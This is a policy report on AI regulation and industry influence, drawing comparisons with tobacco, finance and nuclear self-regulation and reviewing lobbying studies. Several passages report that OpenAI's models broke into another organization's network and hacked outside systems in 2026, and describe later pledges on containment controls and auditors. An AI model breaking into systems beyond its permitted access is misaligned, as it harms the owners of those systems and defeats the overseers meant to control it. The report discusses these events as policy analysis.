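People who agree on little else have asked for AI policy to wait for better evidence. Martin Casado of a16z wants new rules only once researchers understand the marginal risk of AI. Jacob Helberg, an adviser on technology policy, said there "hasn't been massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Seventeen researchers, many of them prominent academics, wrote in 2024 that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues, who collected these statements, warn readers not to treat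 the people quoted as a single group.

Their main objection is that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the risks. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about a chatbot's openly offensive remarks than about its subtler biases. There is no data on an unprecedented accident until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights had made engineers less willing to heed warnings.

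Casper and colleagues then distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing a certain model would be substantive. Process rules might require developers to register large models, assess their risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt an incident-reporting rule now, because the reports would supply the missing evidence.

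Legislators can therefore answer a company that asks for more evidence by proposing a law that would produce some. A company that supports the law probably means what it says. If it objects, it may have other reasons, such as cost or trade secrets, but it can no longer say that it only wants better information. Such a proposal can still fail, though. Congress stopped Brooksley Born when she was only collecting evidence on derivatives.

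Casper and colleagues are less convincing about cost. They call the downside of registering a model "practically negligible", which is fair, since registration means some extra forms. But their list also includes risk assessments by outside experts, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act showed that reports and audits can cost companies many times what regulators expect.

Critics also object to who is asking for more evidence. Five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that the article did not disclose, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI start-ups. The researchers later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not specify which. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make its argument wrong. The 17 also supported incident reporting and a registry, without saying what part regulators should play in either.

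### Who pays for the research

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla had raised the wider problem of funding in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2020 paper comparing large technology companies with the tobacco industry. In an allusion to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they asked readers to imagine more than 10,000 researchers at the world's largest health policy conference, where the harm from tobacco was one of many topics and cigarette makers had funded many of the speakers and much of the event. They also found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined at four leading universities had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one, a result Casper and colleagues reproduce.

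Funding can shape research without anyone faking a result. The tobacco companies' committee paid for much sound, peer-reviewed work, but a lot of it had little to do with smoking. Some of the research attributed lung cancer to pet birds, according to Jones and Sunderland. A technology company could have a similar effect just by funding research on what AI can do but not on whom it harms.

Evidence that funding changed researchers' conclusions is much stronger for tobacco than for AI. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. Abdalla and Abdalla showed that ties to industry are common in AI, but they did not compare the conclusions of researchers with and without those ties. The ties are also harder to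 avoid in AI, because few universities can afford to train the largest models. Ignoring everyone with a connection to industry would mean losing much of what scientists know about the risks.

### When the doubters are right

S.J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later turned against the industry's methods. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green knew the tobacco companies well, but he overstated the point by saying "always".

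In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. The diet food industry said the evidence was too weak. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label while research continued. Scientists found that the tumours came from a process specific to rats, and in 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens and Congress repealed the label requirement. Cigarette makers had made a similar argument about experiments on mice in 1954. But large studies of people had already linked smoking to cancer, whereas most studies of saccharin users found no such link.

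The agency had already banned another sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969. Later reviews did not confirm that it causes cancer, but American food companies are still banned from using it. Once a rule is in force, it has the status quo advantage, so a mistaken rule can last as long as a mistaken delay. Legislators who act on thin evidence can reduce this risk by giving the rule an expiry date.

In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related objection that estimates of the risk from AI with general human abilities are not meaningful, because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, nobody can estimate the probability needed for the C ÷ H test, and a large enough H would justify almost any rule. But the lack of an estimate is no reason to assume that the probability is close to zero.

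An AI rule could also cover the wrong models. SB 1047 covered models above a certain training cost, but researchers have warned that cost is a poor guide to danger. AI capabilities get cheaper so quickly that a dangerous model could soon cost less to train than the bill's threshold. Casper and colleagues accept this weakness but argue that cost and computing power may be the only workable measures until governments can test models well themselves.

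The evidence has also changed since Lofgren's letter. The break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 gave legislators a real case of a kind of risk that had been mostly hypothetical in 2024. The break-in bears directly on rules about testing and containment, but much less on whether AI will help someone make a biological weapon.

### What businesses tell regulators

If AI companies were following the tobacco industry's example, one might expect them to flood regulators with favourable studies. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for a version of this, in which well-funded groups gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Sarah Tran and colleagues, looks for signs of information capture in comments on 40 federal dockets about AI (proposed rules and requests for information). The researchers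 left out very short submissions and mass mailings, then used a language model to find the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of the same length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, which suggests that some companies leave the formal argument to their trade associations.

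Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves either. About 16% of the research they cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities. Tran and colleagues say in their discussion that businesses most often referred to their own research, but their figures show otherwise. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organizations, 13 of which were civil society groups. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

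They also argue that citing so little "conflicts deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they call a potential delay tactic. Their data cannot show this, because they did not check whether the businesses that asked for more evidence were the ones that supplied little. They counted citations, so a company that described its own test results without a footnote would appear to have offered no evidence. Nor did they examine what the citations were for or whether regulators paid attention to them. Companies can also keep regulators ignorant by withholding what they know, which would look the same in this data as having no evidence to share.

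### Companies that warn about their own products

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Cigarette makers, oil companies and banks did nothing similar. The comparison with tobacco fails on this point for these three developers, because a company that wants people to doubt a danger does not usually publicize it.

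The comparison fits other companies better. Casado's request for proof of marginal risk is a familiar demand for evidence. In a March 2026 trial over whether social media is addictive, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products, according to Kayser-Bril.

Kayser-Bril, who writes for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the warnings serve the same purpose as the doubts tobacco companies raised. In 2023 European legislators were addressing discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that people could already document. He argues that by talking about the end of civilization, executives made those harms look small and presented themselves as the only people able to control the technology. He points out that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development and then did not pause.

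The failure to pause is weak evidence, because a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind without making anyone safer. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed that letter. The history of the AI Act is also mixed evidence. Legislators kept the rules on discrimination and added duties for the most powerful general models, so the warnings seem to have led to more regulation of the companies. But the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, which cover many present harms, while the duties for general models took effect in 2025. This is roughly what Kayser-Bril would expect, although officials blamed the delay on missing technical standards.

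In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction theory on 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators may react differently, since they have time for only a few bills a year.

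Publicity is another possible motive. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may impress customers and investors. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and newspapers around the world covered the story. The company released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But such warnings are risky, because legislators can use them to justify a strict law, and plaintiffs can use them to show that the company knew about a danger.

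There is good evidence that some of the concern is sincere. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI model to sell then. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. But a sincere belief can also be convenient, and an executive who holds it may enjoy the attention it brings.

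When a company warns of a danger, its response to a bill addressing that danger is more revealing than the warning, because opposing the bill is usually cheaper than accepting it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although the bill was mainly about catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Kayser-Bril accuses Musk of using the pause letter as a distraction, but Musk publicly supported the bill even though it would probably have applied to his company, xAI.

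## Offers of self-regulation and support for mild rules

Companies facing regulation sometimes cooperate with it. They may promise to follow a code of their own to keep legislators from passing a law, support a mild law to head off a strict one, or support a law that would burden their rivals more than themselves. A company that sincerely wants regulation may do the same, so it is rarely possible to tell its motive from its words alone. Its actions once cooperation becomes expensive are better evidence.

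### Altman in 2023 and 2025

On May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman what rules he would write for AI. Altman proposed safety standards, independent audits, and an agency that could grant and revoke developers' licences. Brown reported that Altman asked for much less when he testified again on May 8, 2025.

| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | "disastrous" |
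| Regulation in general | "essential" | "One federal framework that is light touch" |

Altman did change his position on the main point, since a licence is a form of prior approval, but the contrast is a little unfair. In 2023 he had wanted licences only for the most capable models, and in 2025 he was answering a question from Ted Cruz about heavy-handed, European-style approval.

Altman may have changed his mind because Chinese developers had nearly caught up, which made delay look riskier. The AI Now Institute argues instead that companies dropped their support for rules as power in Washington shifted towards deregulation. Microsoft's shift fits either explanation. The company endorsed licences for the most capable models in May 2023, but two years later its representative Brad Smith sat beside Altman and warned that preapproval would slow innovation.

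### Promises in place of law

A voluntary code can weaken demand for a law. In 2019 the Stanford University researchers Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz published experiments in which they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about modest voluntary programmes. All three groups became less interested in strict regulation, especially if every company in the industry had joined the programme.

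A company that cares only about profit will keep its promise if the chance of being caught breaking it, multiplied by what the company would then lose, is larger than what it would gain by breaking it. If skipping a safety test saves $10 million and discovery would cost $50 million in lost business, the company will run the test only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Laws raise the chance of discovery through inspections and the loss through fines, and a voluntary code needs some substitute for both.

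In April 1964, cigarette makers responded to the Federal Trade Commission's proposed health warnings by announcing an advertising code. They promised not to aim advertisements at people under 21 or use models who looked younger than 25. They hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to enforce the code and let him fine offenders up to $100,000. But any company could leave, and Lorillard did in 1966. In 1967 the commission told Congress that self-regulation had proved ineffectual and that cigarette commercials still appealed to the young. By then Congress had barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements.

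Legislators can test an offer of self-regulation by proposing to turn the company's voluntary code into law. A company that means to keep its promises loses little, and it gains if the law also binds less careful competitors. It might still object to the legal risk, or to losing the freedom to update the code. It has less excuse for refusing to publish the information outsiders would need to check whether it follows the code.

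### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for weaknesses by attacking them before release, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They said they would follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, which presented the commitments as a step towards law.

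Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to check by splitting the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looking for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

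Companies scored lowest on model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the true figure cannot exceed 21%.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, though many got full marks only because they made no such products. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

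A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies had agreed to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. A company with good security also has reasons not to describe it. High scores can mislead too. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also have a commercial reason to publish that. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides abusive images from detection. The commitments were often worded so vaguely that two researchers rating the same item initially disagreed in about a quarter of cases. The scores also cannot show what companies would have done without the commitments.

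### Safety frameworks

Several developers also published safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer will add if it does. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

Some developers have followed their frameworks to their own disadvantage. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in its framework. Others have missed deadlines. Musk's xAI finished its framework about three months after its own deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report, and explained that the release was experimental.

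A company can also rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. Competition makes both changes easy to understand, because it increases what a company gains by breaking its promise (G). The changes are also an argument for a law, because a law would bind rivals too.

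### The White House Accord

By September 2026 OpenAI's models had broken into another organization's network, and Congress was considering a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president welcomed the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

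It was not clear whether the accord was meant to replace a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", which is compatible with both views. Basu also notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, it suggests that an internal safety team helps only when executives listen to it.

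The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The White House said these controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

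These promises are more precise than most from 2023, since it is possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assessments and could profit from stricter requirements, but the history of finance suggests the question is serious.

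### Ratings and derivatives before 2008

Before the financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A strict agency could lose business to a more generous one. The agencies had adopted codes of conduct on conflicts of interest, based on a model code that an international association of regulators published in 2004, but the model code carried no penalties. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. The conflict of interest was only part of the problem, since the agencies had also relied on poor forecasts of house prices.

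Derivatives dealers had also made voluntary commitments. In 1994 Congress's auditors called for regulation of the large dealers that no bank supervisor covered. The next year six Wall Street firms agreed to follow common standards for managing risk and to report regularly to regulators, and Congress did not legislate. AIG, which sold the most damaging credit default swaps, was not part of the agreement. Lehman Brothers, one of the six firms, went bankrupt in September 2008. That month Christopher Cox, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, ended a programme in which the largest investment banks had volunteered for supervision. He said the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

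AI companies will also choose their own auditors under the accord. Congress faced a similar problem with company accounts, and in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act it created a board that inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Congress could create a similar board for AI auditors.

### Support for a mild law

A company can safely support a law it does not expect to pass. In January 2009, as Democrats in Congress prepared a bill to cap emissions, Exxon's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said he would prefer a carbon tax. In 2017 ExxonMobil, BP and Shell backed a plan by two former Republican secretaries of state, James Baker and George Shultz, for a tax starting at $40 a ton. In exchange, the plan would have ended much of the government's regulation of carbon emissions and, in its original version, shielded companies from lawsuits over past emissions.

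In 2021 Greenpeace's investigative journalists, posing as recruiters, secretly filmed Keith McCoy, an Exxon lobbyist. He said a carbon tax was not going to happen, but that supporting one "gives us a talking point". Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, said McCoy's remarks did not represent the company's position.

BP's responses to two specific measures in Washington state reveal more than years of general support for a carbon tax. In 2018 it spent about $13 million to help defeat a carbon fee on the state ballot. It said that it supported a price on carbon but that this measure exempted too many polluters. Three years later it supported a state law that capped emissions and made companies buy permits. BP evidently could accept a real carbon price, but wanted one on its own terms.

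AI companies have also welcomed mild measures. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit models for testing, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it, according to Fortune (2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". But Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who wants stronger oversight, also welcomed the order, so a company's praise for it does not show whether the company wants more regulation or hopes there will be no more. A company that wants more would ask Congress to make the tests compulsory.

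Some mild laws also give companies something in return. The AI Now Institute objected to SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have let developers use a safety certificate as a defence against lawsuits. The institute called this self-certification, although private bodies approved by the state would have issued the certificates. A company's support for such a bill would be more convincing if it continued after legislators removed the legal protection.

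### Support for a law that burdens rivals

Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009. The company had supported federal regulation for most of the decade. Its main competitors opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law limited advertising, which makes it harder for a small brand to win customers from a famous one. It also required the agency's permission for new products but let products already on sale by February 2007 stay on the market.

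A 2005 study of Philip Morris's internal documents by Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found that the company hoped regulation would improve its image and make its business more predictable. But the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and many other health groups also supported the bill Philip Morris backed, because they thought it would save lives. A law can help both the public and the largest company in an industry. After the bill passed, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued to overturn its limits on marketing. Philip Morris did not join them, although the limits hurt it too. In 2015 it joined a lawsuit against the Food and Drug Administration, which had tried to extend the law by claiming the power to review changes to cigarette labels.

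In 2023, critics accused Altman of similarly wanting to burden small rivals, because OpenAI could afford a licence more easily than a start-up could. But Altman had himself proposed a threshold that would exempt small companies, which someone with that motive would be expected to oppose.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of industry influence on American AI policy, but it is an early one. Wei conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024, when the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any regulations on general-purpose AI. None of the interviewees worked for a company developing such systems. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One, an economist, dismissed the idea that rules would keep out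 newcomers when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees worried more that industry would obtain weak rules or none.

A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing more while its competitors have to catch up. In 15 of the interviews, experts pointed to agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. One expert thought that voluntary commitments and safety frameworks in effect set the agenda for regulation. This could happen even if the companies are sincere, because a legislator who needs a draft will naturally start from an existing text. Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy.

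Newer work also gives more attention to weak regulation than to barriers against rivals. The most common mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues found in news articles were arguments against regulation and the evasion of existing laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the concern about barriers more seriously, warning that legislators in a hurry to protect the public may invite capture because they depend on dominant companies for expertise. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Neither argument establishes what a particular company wants from a particular bill.

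### Placing responsibility on users

An industry can also accept that there is a problem but ask its customers to solve it. Ulucanlar and colleagues found that alcohol and gambling companies, for example, attribute harm to a minority of "problem" drinkers and gamblers. In 2004 BP put a calculator on its website that estimated a person's carbon footprint, the greenhouse gases that result from how that person lives. It promoted the idea in a large advertising campaign. William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel had already developed the broader ecological footprint in the 1990s, so BP did not invent the concept.

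BP's customers do burn most of the oil it sells, but a commuter without a bus route has little choice about driving, and few people can change how their electricity is made. Talk of small steps can also reduce support for larger ones. In experiments that David Hagmann and colleagues published in 2019, people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a policy that automatically enrolled households in green energy plans. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the enrolment would achieve.

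AI developers can pass responsibility to users or to deployers, the businesses that build products with their models. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine later published, OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that when people raise police or military uses of AI, companies say the problem "has nothing to do with us". The parents of a boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and in its November 2025 response the company blamed, among other things, his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It had introduced parental controls two months earlier.

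Responsibility should usually go to whoever can most easily prevent the harm. A user can decide not to forge a photograph. Only the developer can change how a model behaves in a long conversation with someone in distress, and a company that sincerely believes in shared responsibility will fix problems like this that its users can't.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Self-regulation has sometimes worked well. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, some of them borrowed from other plants, visit each site regularly and grade it. The institute does not publish the grades, but it announced them at meetings of the companies' chief executives, who did not want to look bad in front of one another. The industry's insurer also charged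 more for plants with poor grades.

A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Government regulators had also tightened their rules, so the improvement was not all due to the institute. The institute also needed the regulators' help. For years it criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

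In a 1994 book, the political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear companies "hostages of each other" because an accident at one plant could have ended the business for all of them. Chemical companies had a similar fear after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and American manufacturers started a safety programme called Responsible Care. At first, the programme had no outside inspections or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies.

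Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all, so they have some of the same reasons to watch one another as nuclear operators had in the 1980s. But those operators were mostly local monopolies that lost nothing by sharing safety lessons, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The nuclear institute could also rely on a government agency that could close a plant, while the auditors that AI companies have promised to hire by December 31 will have no such agency behind them.

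## What lobbying research says about whether arguments change outcomes

Many of the rules that industries argue against never take effect. That alone does not show that the arguments work, or even that a bill is likely to fail once companies start making them. Checking either claim requires knowing how often companies made the same arguments against rules that passed.

### Predictive value

An argument has predictive value if knowing that someone used it should change one's estimate of the outcome. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change:

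odds of defeat after = odds of defeat before × P(argument used | rule defeated) ÷ P(argument used | rule adopted)

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. P(argument used | rule defeated) is the share of defeated rules that opponents used the argument against.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies warn about innovation when fighting 95% of the rules that are defeated and 90% of those that are adopted. A warning would then multiply the odds of defeat by 95/90, or about 1.06. For a bill with an even chance of passing, that would raise the estimated chance of defeat from 50% to a little over 51%, a change a legislator could ignore. The absence of a warning would be more informative, because companies stayed silent about only 5% of the defeated rules and 10% of the adopted ones. It would halve the odds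 of defeat, lowering the chance to 33%. A less common argument, used against 30% of defeated rules and 10% of adopted ones, would triple the odds and raise the chance of defeat to 75%.

Companies tend to warn about innovation, China and costs together, so someone who has heard the first argument can often guess the others. Hearing all three therefore adds less than it would if the arguments were independent, and it would be wrong to multiply three separate ratios.

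An argument may accurately predict an outcome without affecting it. If companies testified only against bills that were already failing, their arguments would predict defeat but not cause it.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Much writing about lobbying describes famous victories, which are not typical. To get a fairer sample for *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the political scientists Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) drew organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to the rates Medicare pays clinical social workers. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. Policy changed on 41% of the issues.

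They found little link between money and winning. Whether a group was defending existing policy predicted its success better than how much money its side had. The American Bankers Association had many lobbyists and contacts in every congressional district, yet for decades banks mostly failed to stop credit unions from expanding. Credit unions had a friendly regulator and a small-town image, and one bank lobbyist complained that people associated them with the savings and loan in *It's a Wonderful Life*.

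This doesn't show that money is useless, because rich groups often face rich opponents, and a group that used its money to win ten years ago may now only have to defend the law it got. *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy* (De Bruycker and Colli, 2023) found an advantage for richer groups, and another for groups whose position matched public opinion. The study covered only six issues. Money may matter more on technical subjects like climate policy because it pays for expertise.

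Baumgartner and colleagues also recorded the arguments on each side of an issue. Each side is a lobbying camp, the term used in this report for everyone who wants the same outcome, whether or not they coordinate. The table compares the camps that defended the status quo with those that challenged it. The last column is the first share divided by the second. It can be used like the ratio in Bayes' rule to help predict which side a speaker is on, but not who will win.

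| Argument | Defenders (64 camps) | Challengers (108 camps) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alternatives need more study | 17.2% | 4.6% | 3.7 |
| The change would set a large precedent | 17.2% | 6.5% | 2.6 |
| The other side's policy would have harmful side effects | 39.1% | 25.0% | 1.6 |
| The other side's policy would impose costs on people or companies | 46.9% | 39.8% | 1.2 |
| A policy is, or is not, workable | 68.8% | 74.1% | 0.9 |

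A lobbyist who asks for more study is therefore probably defending the status quo. Since defenders usually have the advantage anyway, proposals met with requests for more study would tend to fail even if those requests persuaded nobody. Complaints about costs, which AI companies often make, are a much weaker sign that someone is defending the status quo, because people who want change complain about costs almost as much.

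Only two of the 172 camps for which the team had arguments said their policy was necessary for national security or public safety, even though some interviews took place after the September 11 attacks. The team thinks lobbyists avoid dramatic claims because congressional staff know the subject and would take them less seriously. AI companies often appeal to national security in hearings. They may do so less in private meetings, or AI may be an unusual issue.

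### How often lobbyists change the frame

Baumgartner and colleagues found that new frames rarely took hold by the next Congress, though politicians and journalists often assume that whoever frames an issue best will win. Of the 98 issues they studied, a new frame came to dominate the debate on one and joined the existing frames on three.

Telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War of 1898. They had public support and no organized opposition, and in May 2000 the House voted for abolition with only two members against. The Senate ran out of time. The economy then weakened and the budget surplus disappeared. These changes, much more than clever lobbying, led legislators to see the tax as money the government needed.

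One of the partial changes looks more like a success for lobbyists. Congress was considering a permanent ban on taxing internet sales, and the debate was over whether to avoid new taxes or protect the revenue of states and cities. Physical shops then argued that it was unfair to tax a product in a shop but not online. *Goals, Salience, and the Nature of Advocacy* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2006) reports that momentum for the ban stopped as the shops and state and county governments mobilized, and that Congress passed only a temporary moratorium. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the fairness argument and how much to the arrival of powerful new opponents.

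Lobbyists have good reasons not to keep changing their arguments. The typical issue involved 19 prominent advocates, many of whom would resist a frame that hurt them. Allies have to agree on a new message, and a lobbyist who gives a congressional aide a different reason every few months loses credibility. Still, many groups tried to connect their issues to national security after September 11. For example, a trade association for road sign makers asked for more federal money, arguing that better signs would prevent traffic jams after a terrorist attack.

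These results may apply less well to AI. Most of the issues in the sample were old, and Baumgartner and colleagues stress that they could not study how people first frame an issue. Legislators have debated general AI laws for only a few years, so the first frames may still be forming. Four years is also a short time to look for an argument's effects, since the argument that courts sentence innocent people to death took many years to change how Americans discussed capital punishment.

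### When business loses

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed the Commission officials responsible, who identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 companies and groups that had taken positions on them. For each issue, the officials placed everyone's position on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final result and what would have happened without a new law. The researchers then calculated:

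success = |x − r| − |x − o|

Here x is what the group wanted, r is the result if no law passed, and o is the actual outcome. The score is positive if the law moved policy towards the group's position and negative if it moved policy away.

One issue was how much noise car tyres could make. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no new limits (0 on the scale), which was also what would happen if the law failed. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres (100). The final law went about three-quarters of the way towards their position (75). The environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

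Across all the issues, 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, compared with 39% and 44% of businesses and their associations. Citizen groups are those whose cause has no direct connection with their members' jobs. The gap depended on how far apart the interest groups' positions were. Business had an average score of about +10 where there was little conflict and −9 where there was a lot. After accounting for other differences, Dür and colleagues could not distinguish the success of business from that of citizen groups on the least contested issues.

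The scoring puts actors who prefer the status quo at a disadvantage, because a manufacturer that wants no law, for example, cannot score above zero. This applied to more than a third of the business actors, but excluding such cases did not change the findings. Business could also get part of what it wanted despite a negative score. On the typical issue, the final law was closer to what business wanted than to what citizen groups wanted. Business lost ground compared with having no law, but may have limited the loss.

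American results are similar. *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) returned to the 98 Washington issues and found that when business faced opposition, it was less likely to achieve its goals than citizen interests, a category that included unions. When nobody opposed it, business was much more likely to succeed than other unopposed groups. But business was unopposed on only nine issues, so a few different outcomes could have changed that finding.

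Their notes also show how an outcome can change while the arguments stay much the same. In 2000 citizen groups were winning the fights over abolishing the estate tax and storing nuclear waste, but by 2002 business had won both. Opponents of the estate tax had already been calling it the "death tax" for years when President Clinton vetoed its abolition in 2000. George W. Bush, who supported abolition, took office in 2001 and signed a law that year to phase the tax out. Someone who looked only at 2001 might have credited the name for the law's passage.

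### Where the odds start

Applying Bayes' rule also requires the odds, before anyone argues, that a proposal will pass, and these vary enormously. Hojnacki and colleagues (2006) report that members of Congress introduced roughly 9,000 bills in 1999 and 2000 and passed 465 substantive laws. The European Commission, by contrast, usually proposes a law only when it expects the law to pass. Dür and colleagues report that, of the 116 proposals from 2008 settled by the time they wrote, only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn.

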